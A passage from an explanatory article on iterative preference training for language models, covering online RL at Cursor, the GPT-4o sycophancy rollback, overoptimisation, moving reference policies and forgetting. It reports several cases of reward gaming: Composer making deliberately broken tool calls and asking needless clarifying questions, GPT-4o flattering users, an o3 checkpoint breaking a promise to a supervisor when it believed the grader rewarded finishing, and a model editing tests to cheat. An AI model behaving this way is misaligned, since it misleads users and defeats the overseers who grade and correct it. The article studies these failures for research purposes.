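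They also report results for a simpler method, in which the model imitates its own highest-rated responses and never trains on the rejected ones. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% over two rounds, then fell to 6.6% by the fourth.

Widening the gap between the good and bad answers in each pair lets training continue for longer, but the judge still has no information that the policy lacks. If the policy has learned a false rule about tenancy law, it will give high scores to confident answers that repeat the error, and the wider gap will reinforce that error more effectively.

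### Live users

Users of a deployed product produce judgments as a by-product of using it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on them several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

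$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update, so users are always reacting to a very recent version of the model.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful but doesn't show that the model wrote better code.

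Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. In tests with users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor found both problems and changed the reward.

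Live use also brings in new prompts, which a fixed pool cannot do. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same chat model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on Meta's measure of how deeply users engaged.

Meta was more cautious about using reactions as rewards. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five of them, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation were reliable enough to use, and they were used only to select training examples. Paid annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

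### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that thumbs-down ratings are often informative, since they usually mean that something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable responses, and in the company's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Other changes in the same update, including one to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, may also have contributed to the sycophancy.

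Adding a new reward signal can change which reply scores higher, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose a tenant tells a model that they plan to stop paying rent until the landlord replaces a stained carpet. The main reward scores a candid warning one point above an enthusiastic reply, while predicted thumbs-up ratings put the enthusiastic reply two points ahead. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the warning scores 0.4 points higher overall. If they make up 40%, the enthusiastic reply scores 0.2 points higher.

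More recent data would not have helped, because the ratings already came from current users reacting to the product's own responses. The ratings measured whether people liked a reply when they read it, and a tenant who likes the enthusiastic reply may think differently after getting an eviction notice. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

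OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and those with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response.

An A/B test can show that a reward model has wrongly predicted how users will react. Meta's reward model rated the twelfth version above its predecessor on 71% of user prompts, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. Because the test measures success by users' reactions, it can't show that those reactions are a poor guide. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

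## What goes wrong when rounds repeat

New judgments correct some of the mistakes that a frozen reward model would repeat, but the policy then trains against the corrected model and can exploit its remaining mistakes. Overoptimisation can therefore return in every round. Repetition also adds a new kind of risk, because each round's policy shapes the next round's data and sometimes its reference policy.

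### Overoptimisation across four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the full training process using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure true quality at any point. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated judge labelled them. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy could move far enough for overoptimisation to appear.

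They varied three choices that any developer who trains in rounds has to make, and ran nearly every combination with eight random seeds:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | The latest round; an equally large sample from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling everything worked best |
| Reward used to train the policy | The latest reward model; the average or the minimum of all the models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
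| Starting point of the policy | The supervised model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's start and finish | The supervised model was most reliable |

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, the true reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. The average scores did not show the whole problem. In every round, the distributions of learned and true rewards moved apart at high KL, most rapidly in the first.

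Pooling probably helped mainly by providing more labels, since the pooled data had grown to four times the size of one round's by the end. A sample of the same size as one round, drawn from all the rounds, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. But the age of the labels mattered too. A reward model that learned only from the fourth round's labels prevented the collapse that an equal number of first-round labels had allowed. (This was the one configuration with four seeds instead of eight.)

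When each round continued from the previous round's policy, runs that overoptimised in the second round did not recover, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long training making the policy less random, which leaves little variety for a better reward model to work with. Blending the policies from the start and end of the previous round gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds still did not recover. Restarting from the supervised model discards what the policy learned along with its mistakes, which limits each round to what one training run can achieve.

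In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong and colleagues also started each round from the previous policy and saw no loss of quality. The reference policy may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues kept the original model as the reference throughout, whereas Wolf and colleagues, when they started from a new policy, penalised the model only for moving away from that new policy. The failure could therefore come from the moving reference as much as from the starting point.

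Larger reward models narrowed the differences between the options. By the fourth round, taking the average or the minimum of the scores from several 160-million-parameter models performed almost as well as pooling all the data. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for the models laboratories train today.

### When retraining doesn't correct the reward model

More judgments cannot fix a reward model that is too simple to represent what people want. In the carpet example, people prefer a paragraph to either one sentence or three pages. Suppose the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points for each step up in length. Then the shortest or the longest answer always scores highest. If the reward model learns from only the latest round, the policy may alternate between very short and very long answers.

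In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a related failure, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the policy's outputs reinforces them. In their small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model had too little capacity. They trace the failure to a term missing from the standard policy update, which treats the reward model as fixed even though it will next be trained on the policy's responses.

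Calculating the missing term exactly is impractical for a large network, so they estimate it from how retraining changed the reward. In its simplest form, the correction for a response is

$$r_t(x,y) - r_{t-1}(x,y)$$

where $r_t$ is the current reward model and $r_{t-1}$ the one before it. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the previous model was probably overrating it and the current one may still be, so the correction lowers the score further. If retraining has raised the score, the response gets a bonus.

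The benefit was modest in a test with Llama 3.2 1B. On questions designed to test truthfulness, the corrected policy after 500 iterations won 242 comparisons against ordinary iterative training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version of the correction with access to the simulated judge's true preferences won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but a developer would not have that information. Gauthier and colleagues trained only the final layer of the reward model, which limited what it could learn from each round.

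### How a moving reference policy compounds a preference

Rounds can go wrong even if the judge is perfect. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated training with IPO and assume that each round learns people's preferences exactly. The policy after round $t$ then determines the next one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\; e^{\,w_t(y)/\beta}$$

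This has the same form as the exact solution for a reward, with a win rate $w_t(y)$ in place of the reward. The win rate is the chance that people prefer $y$ to a response drawn from that round's sampling mix. A share λ of the mix comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. α sets how far the reference moves toward the latest policy each round. With α = 0 the reference never changes, and with α = 1 the latest policy replaces it every round.

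Suppose there are only two responses, 70% of people prefer A to B, β is 0.2, and the policy starts by writing each half the time. Against A, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 30%. Against B, A wins 70% and B wins 50%. A's win rate is therefore always 0.2 higher than B's, so each round multiplies the reference's odds of A by $e^{0.2/0.2}$, or about 2.7.

| Round | Probability of A, fixed reference | Probability of A, reference replaced each round |
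|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 73% | 98% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% |

Replacing the reference model after each round counts the same preference again each time, whereas a fixed reference starts every round from even odds and gives the same result. With replacement, five rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.04. The model then almost never produces B, even though 30% of people prefer it.

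Moving the reference only part of the way slows this but still strengthens the final preference. With α = 0.5, A settles at 88%, and with α = 0.8 it settles at 99%.

Chen and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of responses when preferences are consistent, meaning that people's choices fit a single ranking and a response beats one far below it at least as often as one just below it. If the developer replaces the reference every round, the top response's probability approaches 100%. If the reference moves only part of the way, that probability can still get arbitrarily close to 100% as α rises or β falls.

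More on-policy sampling can concentrate the policy further when there are more than two responses. Two good answers might both beat a poor one 95% of the time, so comparisons with poor answers barely separate them. As the policy improves, it mostly produces good answers, which are then compared with each other, so the difference between them counts for more. This helps the policy find the best answer but reduces variety.

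### Preferences that go in a circle

When people's preferences form a cycle, repeated training may never settle. Suppose 70% of people prefer a brief answer about the carpet to a detailed one, 70% prefer a detailed answer to a friendly one, and 70% prefer a friendly answer to a brief one. The policy starts with 80% brief answers, 10% detailed and 10% friendly. All comparisons are between the policy's own responses, β is 0.2, and the developer replaces the reference every round.

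Friendly answers do well at first because most of their rivals are brief, and after five rounds the formula gives them 88% of the probability. Detailed answers then do well because most of their rivals are friendly, and after ten rounds they have 77%. People's preferences stay the same throughout, though a developer who looked only at the policy might think they had changed.

For a three-way cycle in which each winner is preferred with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, Chen and colleagues show that the equal mix of answers is unstable when

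$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Here $a$ is 0.2 and λ is 1, so the second term is one third and the instability begins when α exceeds about 0.82. If the developer replaces the reference entirely, any amount of on-policy sampling makes the mix unstable.

They also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy, for any pattern of preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P - \tfrac12 \rVert < 1$$

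$P$ is the table of win probabilities, and the double bars measure how far it is from a table of ties (formally, its spectral norm). In the carpet example this number is about 0.35, so training is certain to converge for α below 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.82, neither the convergence guarantee nor the proof of instability applies. A developer can make training more stable by keeping more of the original reference, strengthening the KL penalty, or taking more of the compared responses from a fixed source.

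Chen and colleagues ran the formula on sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Higher α and weaker penalties produced larger swings in the sets with cycles and less variety in the sets with consistent preferences. There were 4,924 consistent sets and 118 with cycles, but these counts are weak evidence of how common cycles are, because the researchers picked one rated quality at random for each pair and derived a win probability from the two scores. Comparing different pairs on different qualities could itself create a cycle. The simulation also updated four probabilities directly for 3,000 rounds, whereas developers train a whole network and usually stop after a few rounds.

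### Why refreshing the reference can still help

In practice, updating the reference model during training often improves results. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did this with fixed preference datasets, either copying the policy into the reference at regular intervals or blending a share of the policy's weights into it at every step.

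With a Llama 3 8B base model, copying the policy into the reference model every 32 steps raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.2% to 27.7%, and its Arena-Hard score from 15.9% to 20.2%. IPO gained more on AlpacaEval, from 14.4% to 28.1%, but KTO gained only about two points. In tests on Pythia models, training with a refreshed reference also produced better-rated responses than ordinary training at the same high KL divergence from the supervised model. Lowering β alone did not achieve this, so refreshing the reference and lowering β are less interchangeable in real training than in the two-response calculation.

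Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that refreshing the reference model helps because it restores DPO's gradient. As training separates the two responses in a pair, the loss flattens. If the preferred response has lost probability along the way, the gradient is then too small to restore it. Copying the policy into the reference resets both implicit rewards to zero, which makes the gradient large again. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the dataset, while the versions with a refreshed reference moved it to the preferred sequences.

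These results are compatible with the theory, partly because the benchmarks measure win rates, which can rise as a policy collapses. In the two-response example, suppose people compare the policy's answers with answers from the original even mix. A policy that writes A 73% of the time wins 54.6% of these comparisons, and one that writes A 99% of the time wins nearly 60%, because always giving the majority's favourite is the best way to win. Narrower output is a real drawback, as it was for the models that learned from synthetic labels, but win rates do not measure it.

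The amount of refreshing matters too. Chen and colleagues calculate where the policy ends up if the rounds continue indefinitely, while Gorbatovski and colleagues stopped after a limited training run. Even within that run, too much refreshing did harm. These are the results for Reddit summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| How the reference changed | Wins against ordinary DPO | Losses |
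|---|---|---|
| Copied every 512 steps | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| Copied every 64 steps | 30.4% | 59.6% |
| 60% of the policy blended in at each step | 46.6% | 41.2% |
| 80% blended in at each step | 19.0% | 75.4% |

The right amount also depends on the model. The same 80% blend and an even shorter copying interval worked well for Llama 3. A developer has to tune it and should track variety as well as win rates.

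### Biases that build up

A slight bias in the judge can compound just as a real preference can. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 4B chat model a trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck, and then trained it repeatedly with DPO. Each round used the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected, as if users always liked the newer version better.

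The trait grew when each round continued from the previous round's model, in some runs until it reached an extreme, but it mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. The only exception was with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait stopped growing after the second round. As in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the reference model changed together with the starting model, so either could be responsible for the difference.

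Preference training seems to matter here, because plain fine-tuning on a model's own text rarely amplified a trait. Roe and colleagues found only 12 cases of substantial growth across 270 trials with model-written documents. But their DPO experiment is a harsher test than ordinary preference collection, because nobody judged the responses. Real users might reject an extreme version of a trait they had liked in moderation. Traits that people favour slightly in every comparison are the most likely to build up, and the agreeableness behind the GPT-4o rollback may be one of them.

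Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that biases also accumulate when a model judges the responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for four rounds of 5,000 new prompts each. One version used an external reward model as the judge and another used the policy's implicit reward. In both, the mix of qualities that stood out in the responses, such as clarity or a formal tone, drifted further from the original. Both versions also became worse at picking the more harmless or more honest of two existing responses.

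Their remedy, preference feature preservation, keeps that mix roughly constant:

1. GPT-4o reads the original human comparisons and infers which qualities decided each one.
2. A classifier learns to predict the relevant qualities from the prompt alone.
3. In each round, the method adjusts the classifier's predictions for the new prompts until the overall shares match the original data.
4. GPT-4o turns each prompt's assigned qualities into instructions, and the policy follows them when it writes its responses.

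If conciseness decided 20% of the original comparisons about style, about 20% of the prompts in every round come with a request to be concise, even when the judge generally favors long answers.

| Method, after four rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reward model as judge | 13.1% | 6.53 | 1,709 |
| Implicit reward as judge | 14.2% | 6.56 | 2,412 |
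| Preference feature preservation | 15.2% | 6.88 | 1,187 |

The method needed to match the original shares, and it scored only 12.5% on AlpacaEval without that adjustment. With it, accuracy at picking the more harmless response rose from 47% to 73% over the four rounds, and accuracy on honesty rose from 63% to 81%. Both measures test how the model ranks existing responses, and Tang and colleagues found that such rankings are a poor guide to what a model writes.

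GPT-4o both assigned the qualities and measured how far they had drifted, so its systematic errors could affect both training and testing. Holding the mix constant helps only while the original mix is right. If users come to want longer answers, the method will hold the policy to the old preference.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Long training may also change why a model behaves well. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two apart.

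Researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. If each copy then does what its own documents say the grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in most tests.

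They applied it to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then can't finish a coding task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
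|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the documents described the grader as valuing honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so an ordinary test under that condition would have made it look more trustworthy. The gap also widened for trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the increase was clear in some coding tests and uncertain in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against company leaders and left out the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

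Højmark and colleagues separately tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one point of style, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The o3 result comes from a single training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so a released model might behave differently. The run also did not collect human preferences in rounds, and nobody has shown that repeated preference training has the same effect. If it does, new judgments could teach a policy what the current judge wants without making it more reliable when no one is judging.

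## How deeply each approach learns a task

Splitting a label budget across rounds could leave a policy with a shallow grasp of each task. A developer might therefore expect a trade-off, in which one-step training learns one task deeply while iterative training adapts easily but learns each task less thoroughly. Whether that is true depends on what depth means, and there are at least three reasonable ways to measure it:

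| Measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Fit | Check how many held-out comparisons from the task the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly, and by what margin |
| Quality of answers | Have a judge compare the policy's new answers with those of a fixed opponent |
| Retention | Train the policy on something else, then repeat both tests |

A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another. Tang and colleagues' offline policies, for example, ranked pairs of answers better than the online ones but generated worse answers.

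Two policies that rank the training pairs equally well can also differ in how much they retain after later training. Suppose both rank a pair of answers correctly, one with an implicit reward margin of 0.1 and the other with a margin of 2. If later training lowers both margins by 0.5, the first policy gets the pair wrong and the second still gets it right. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so extra passes through the same pairs can widen the margin, which is a plausible way for one-step training to learn a task more deeply.

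In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, a policy's harmlessness margin shrank during later helpfulness training, but the policy still ranked 61.4% of the harmlessness pairs correctly. Earlier training also affects how well a policy learns the next task. Harmlessness training had lowered accuracy on the helpfulness pairs to 38.1%, and helpfulness training raised it only to 57.8%.

### Spending 12,000 labels

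Suppose a developer can collect 12,000 preference judgments. One-step training can use them all on answers from the starting policy and make several passes through them. If the developer instead collects them in four rounds of 3,000, the last round has only 3,000 judgments on answers close to what the policy writes by then. If the developer pools the data and makes one pass per round, the policy trains on the oldest batch four times and on the newest batch once.

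Smaller batches give less precise estimates. Suppose people prefer one of two phrasings 51.5% of the time. With 12,000 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval runs from 50.6% to 52.4%, which is enough to identify the preferred phrasing. With 3,000, the interval runs from 49.7% to 53.3%, and because it includes 50%, the preference could go either way. Pooling labels from all rounds removes this disadvantage as long as the policy keeps writing both phrasings. The loss of precision is serious only if each round discards the earlier labels, or if the answers change so much that those labels no longer apply.

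One-step training may miss an important comparison entirely. In the carpet example, suppose the starting policy writes one sentence 60% of the time, a paragraph almost 40% of the time, and three pages once in 10,000 answers. The 12,000 pairs contain two or three of the three-page answers, and only about one comparison between three pages and a paragraph. If the fitted reward again adds one point for each step up in length, the best policy with β = 0.1 writes three pages about 85% of the time.

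The first 3,000 labels of the iterative run lead to the same mistake. But the second round contains about 780 comparisons between a three-page output and a one-paragraph output, enough to correct it. More passes through the original 12,000 pairs would not supply those comparisons and could make overfitting worse.

The result changes if the starting policy writes three pages 1% of the time. The 12,000 pairs then include about 94 comparisons between three pages and a paragraph, enough to show that most people prefer the paragraph. One-step training can then avoid the mistake without a second round, provided the model can represent a preference for medium length.

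One-step training is therefore likely to work better when the dataset already contains the answers that matter and the model still has to learn which of several similar answers people prefer. Collecting preferences in rounds is likely to work better when training moves the policy a long way, as it does with a small β, towards answers that were rare at the start.

### Adding one more labelling phase

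Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with a fixed total of roughly 10,000 labels per task. They varied how many times they stopped training to collect new labels. An open reward model supplied the labels in place of humans.

BPO also changes the reference policy, using whichever policy generated the current batch rather than keeping the supervised model throughout. With two phases, the policy trains on about 5,000 labelled pairs, becomes the new reference, generates a second batch of answers and trains on those.

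The table shows how often the reward model preferred each policy's answers to human-written ones, averaged over three runs:

| Labels | Reference policy | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start (offline DPO) | Fixed | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Two phases (BPO) | Replaced once | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| New at every step (DPO) | Fixed | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| New at every step (BPO) | Replaced at every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

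A second phase added 8.2 points on summaries and 6.9 on helpfulness at no extra labelling cost. Xu and colleagues emphasise that two phases roughly matched ordinary DPO with fresh labels at every step, but BPO with fresh labels at every step did better, by 9 points on summaries and 4 on helpfulness.

The gain from two phases may not come entirely from the new labels, because the reference changed at the same time. The runs with labels at every step separate the two effects. With a fixed reference, fresh labels added 5.2 points on summaries and 8.4 on helpfulness. Updating the reference as well added another 12.3 points on summaries and 2.9 on helpfulness, so on summaries it mattered more than the labels did. There is no two-phase experiment with new labels and a fixed reference, which would settle the question for two phases.

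Xu and colleagues also kept β at 0.1 for every method. A moving reference restrains the policy less at the same β, which may account for some of BPO's advantage. They did rule out the explanation that BPO does better simply because its newer reference is a better model. Ordinary online DPO still did worse than BPO when its fixed reference was a model that had already finished BPO training.

Frequent updates made training unstable. BPO deteriorated early in training when it collected labels at every step and trained only one set of low-rank weights (a small add-on to the frozen model). Xu and colleagues solved this by training five sets and merging them, and they used five sets for the other methods too.

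This comparison is less favourable to one-step training than the 12,000-label example because each policy used each labelled pair only once, so it does not test whether several passes would have closed the gap. The same reward model was used to label the pairs and evaluate the results, so the win rates measure how well each policy learned to produce responses that this model rates highly.

### How many rounds known preferences need

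Two rounds also appear in a theoretical result. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study two procedures that update a policy repeatedly from pairwise preferences. One of them is the formula for repeated training in the previous section, with a fixed reference and all comparisons between the policy's own answers. Leaving out the prompt, it is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\text{average of } U(y', y) \text{ over } y' \sim \pi_t\Big)$$

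Here $U(y',y)$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $y'$. One natural choice is the win probability minus one half, divided by β.

If preferences follow a single reward, so that $U(y',y) = r(y) - r(y')$, then the average is $r(y)$ minus a constant that doesn't depend on $y$. Normalizing the probabilities cancels this constant. Every round then produces the same policy, so one round is enough however strong the preferences are.

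More rounds matter only when no single reward fits the preferences, as happens when they form a cycle. The size of the mismatch is

$$s = \min_{r}\, \max_{y,\,y'}\, \big|\,U(y',y) - \big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big|$$

When $s$ is small, the first round gives nearly the same policy as ordinary training with a reward equal to each answer's average advantage over the reference policy's answers. The second round adds a correction for the cycles that is proportional to $s$. Later rounds add changes that are small even compared with $s$. If $s = 0.1$, each round leaves at most a tenth of the remaining distance to the final policy, so at most 1% of the original distance remains after two rounds.

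The condition concerns cycles rather than weak preferences, although a strong KL penalty also makes $s$ smaller. In the earlier cycle of brief, detailed and friendly answers, where each winner is preferred 70% of the time, $s$ equals $0.2/\beta$. When β is 2, $s$ is 0.1. When β is 0.2, $s$ is 1, and the guarantee no longer implies any progress per round.

Koriyama and Liang assume that the strength of every preference is known, bounded and unchanging, that the reference stays fixed, and that each round finds the exact optimum. They tested the approximation only in a small simulation with 20 responses. No round collects new labels, so the theorem applies to how many rounds it takes to use known preferences, not how many rounds of labelling a developer needs to discover them, which is the problem in the 12,000-label example.

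### When a policy's own answers are poor training data

Answers from a nearly current policy are not always the best ones to label. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO for two rounds, trying every combination of static and on-policy pairs. The static pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by many language models. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy generated two answers to each of the same prompts. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pairs.

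The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

| Round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Static only | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy only | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Static, static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Static, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
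| On-policy, static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama always gained more from training on its own answers (on-policy data), while Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia always did better with static pairs. Zephyr needed static pairs first, and its own answers were much more useful after that. A static round followed by an on-policy round beat two on-policy rounds by 14 points.

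Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the policy rarely writes a good answer, so comparing its own answers teaches it little about what people want, and diverse answers from other sources help more. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, the policy already writes reasonable answers, and high-quality pairs close to its own level help it improve further. The Llama model had been through preference training before the experiment, which fits this account.

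To separate the type of data from its source, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama. These were off-policy for Zephyr, but less diverse and of higher quality than the static pairs. In the first round, they added only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the static pairs. After a static round, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more static pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers. Quality therefore explains part of the change between stages, but Zephyr's own answers had a further advantage. (By diversity, Sun and colleagues mean how differently a model scores the two answers in a pair, not how much answers vary across the dataset.)

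They propose a simple test for which stage a policy is in:

1. Take two answers from the current policy and two from the static dataset for the same prompt.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's answers with each static answer, which makes four comparisons.
3. Repeat this for about 2,000 prompts and add up the wins.
4. Train on static pairs if the static answers win more often, and on the policy's own answers otherwise.

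The test takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of training. Before training, Llama's answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a static round, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. The paper's caption defines the score as the static answers' share, but the numbers match the rule only if it is the policy's share. The test picked the better dataset in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models with three starting points each. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when Zephyr's answers won 58% of the comparisons but static pairs improved the model more.

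The results for weak models may partly reflect how the on-policy pairs were made. The policy wrote only two answers per prompt, and these often differ little, whereas Dong and colleagues chose the best and worst of 8 or 16. Better writers also produced the answers in the static pairs, much like the teacher's summaries in the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia all scored below 10%, and many of the differences between their runs are only a point or two. Both the labels and the stage boundary were based on PairRM's judgments rather than people's.

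The pattern was similar but less reliable with another preference loss, SLiC-HF. Llama's score fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it was trained on its own answers after a static round, even though the test had indicated using them.

### How much later training erases

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training *catastrophic forgetting*. Most recent comparisons of on-policy and off-policy training use tasks with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is right. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about training on preferences, which have no right answers to check against.

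Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured accuracy on that task and on others. For supervised fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and the researchers kept the correct ones. GRPO trained on the policy's own answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement:

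| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
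| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO differs from fine-tuning in several ways, but removing its KL penalty made little difference in most runs. A simpler reinforcement-learning method learned less and still forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own (on-policy) answers limited the forgetting.

Their most relevant test for training in rounds used only fine-tuning. When the starting model wrote all the answers once, before training, the model forgot a lot. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, it did as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Refreshing the answers between rounds therefore prevented most of the forgetting without generating new answers at every step.

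Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest in *RL's Razor* that this happens because a new task usually has many good solutions, and training on the policy's own successes finds one close to what the policy already does. Suppose a policy writes correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75% A and 25% B, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original policy. Training on demonstrations that all use B also makes the policy correct every time, but at a divergence of 2.30.

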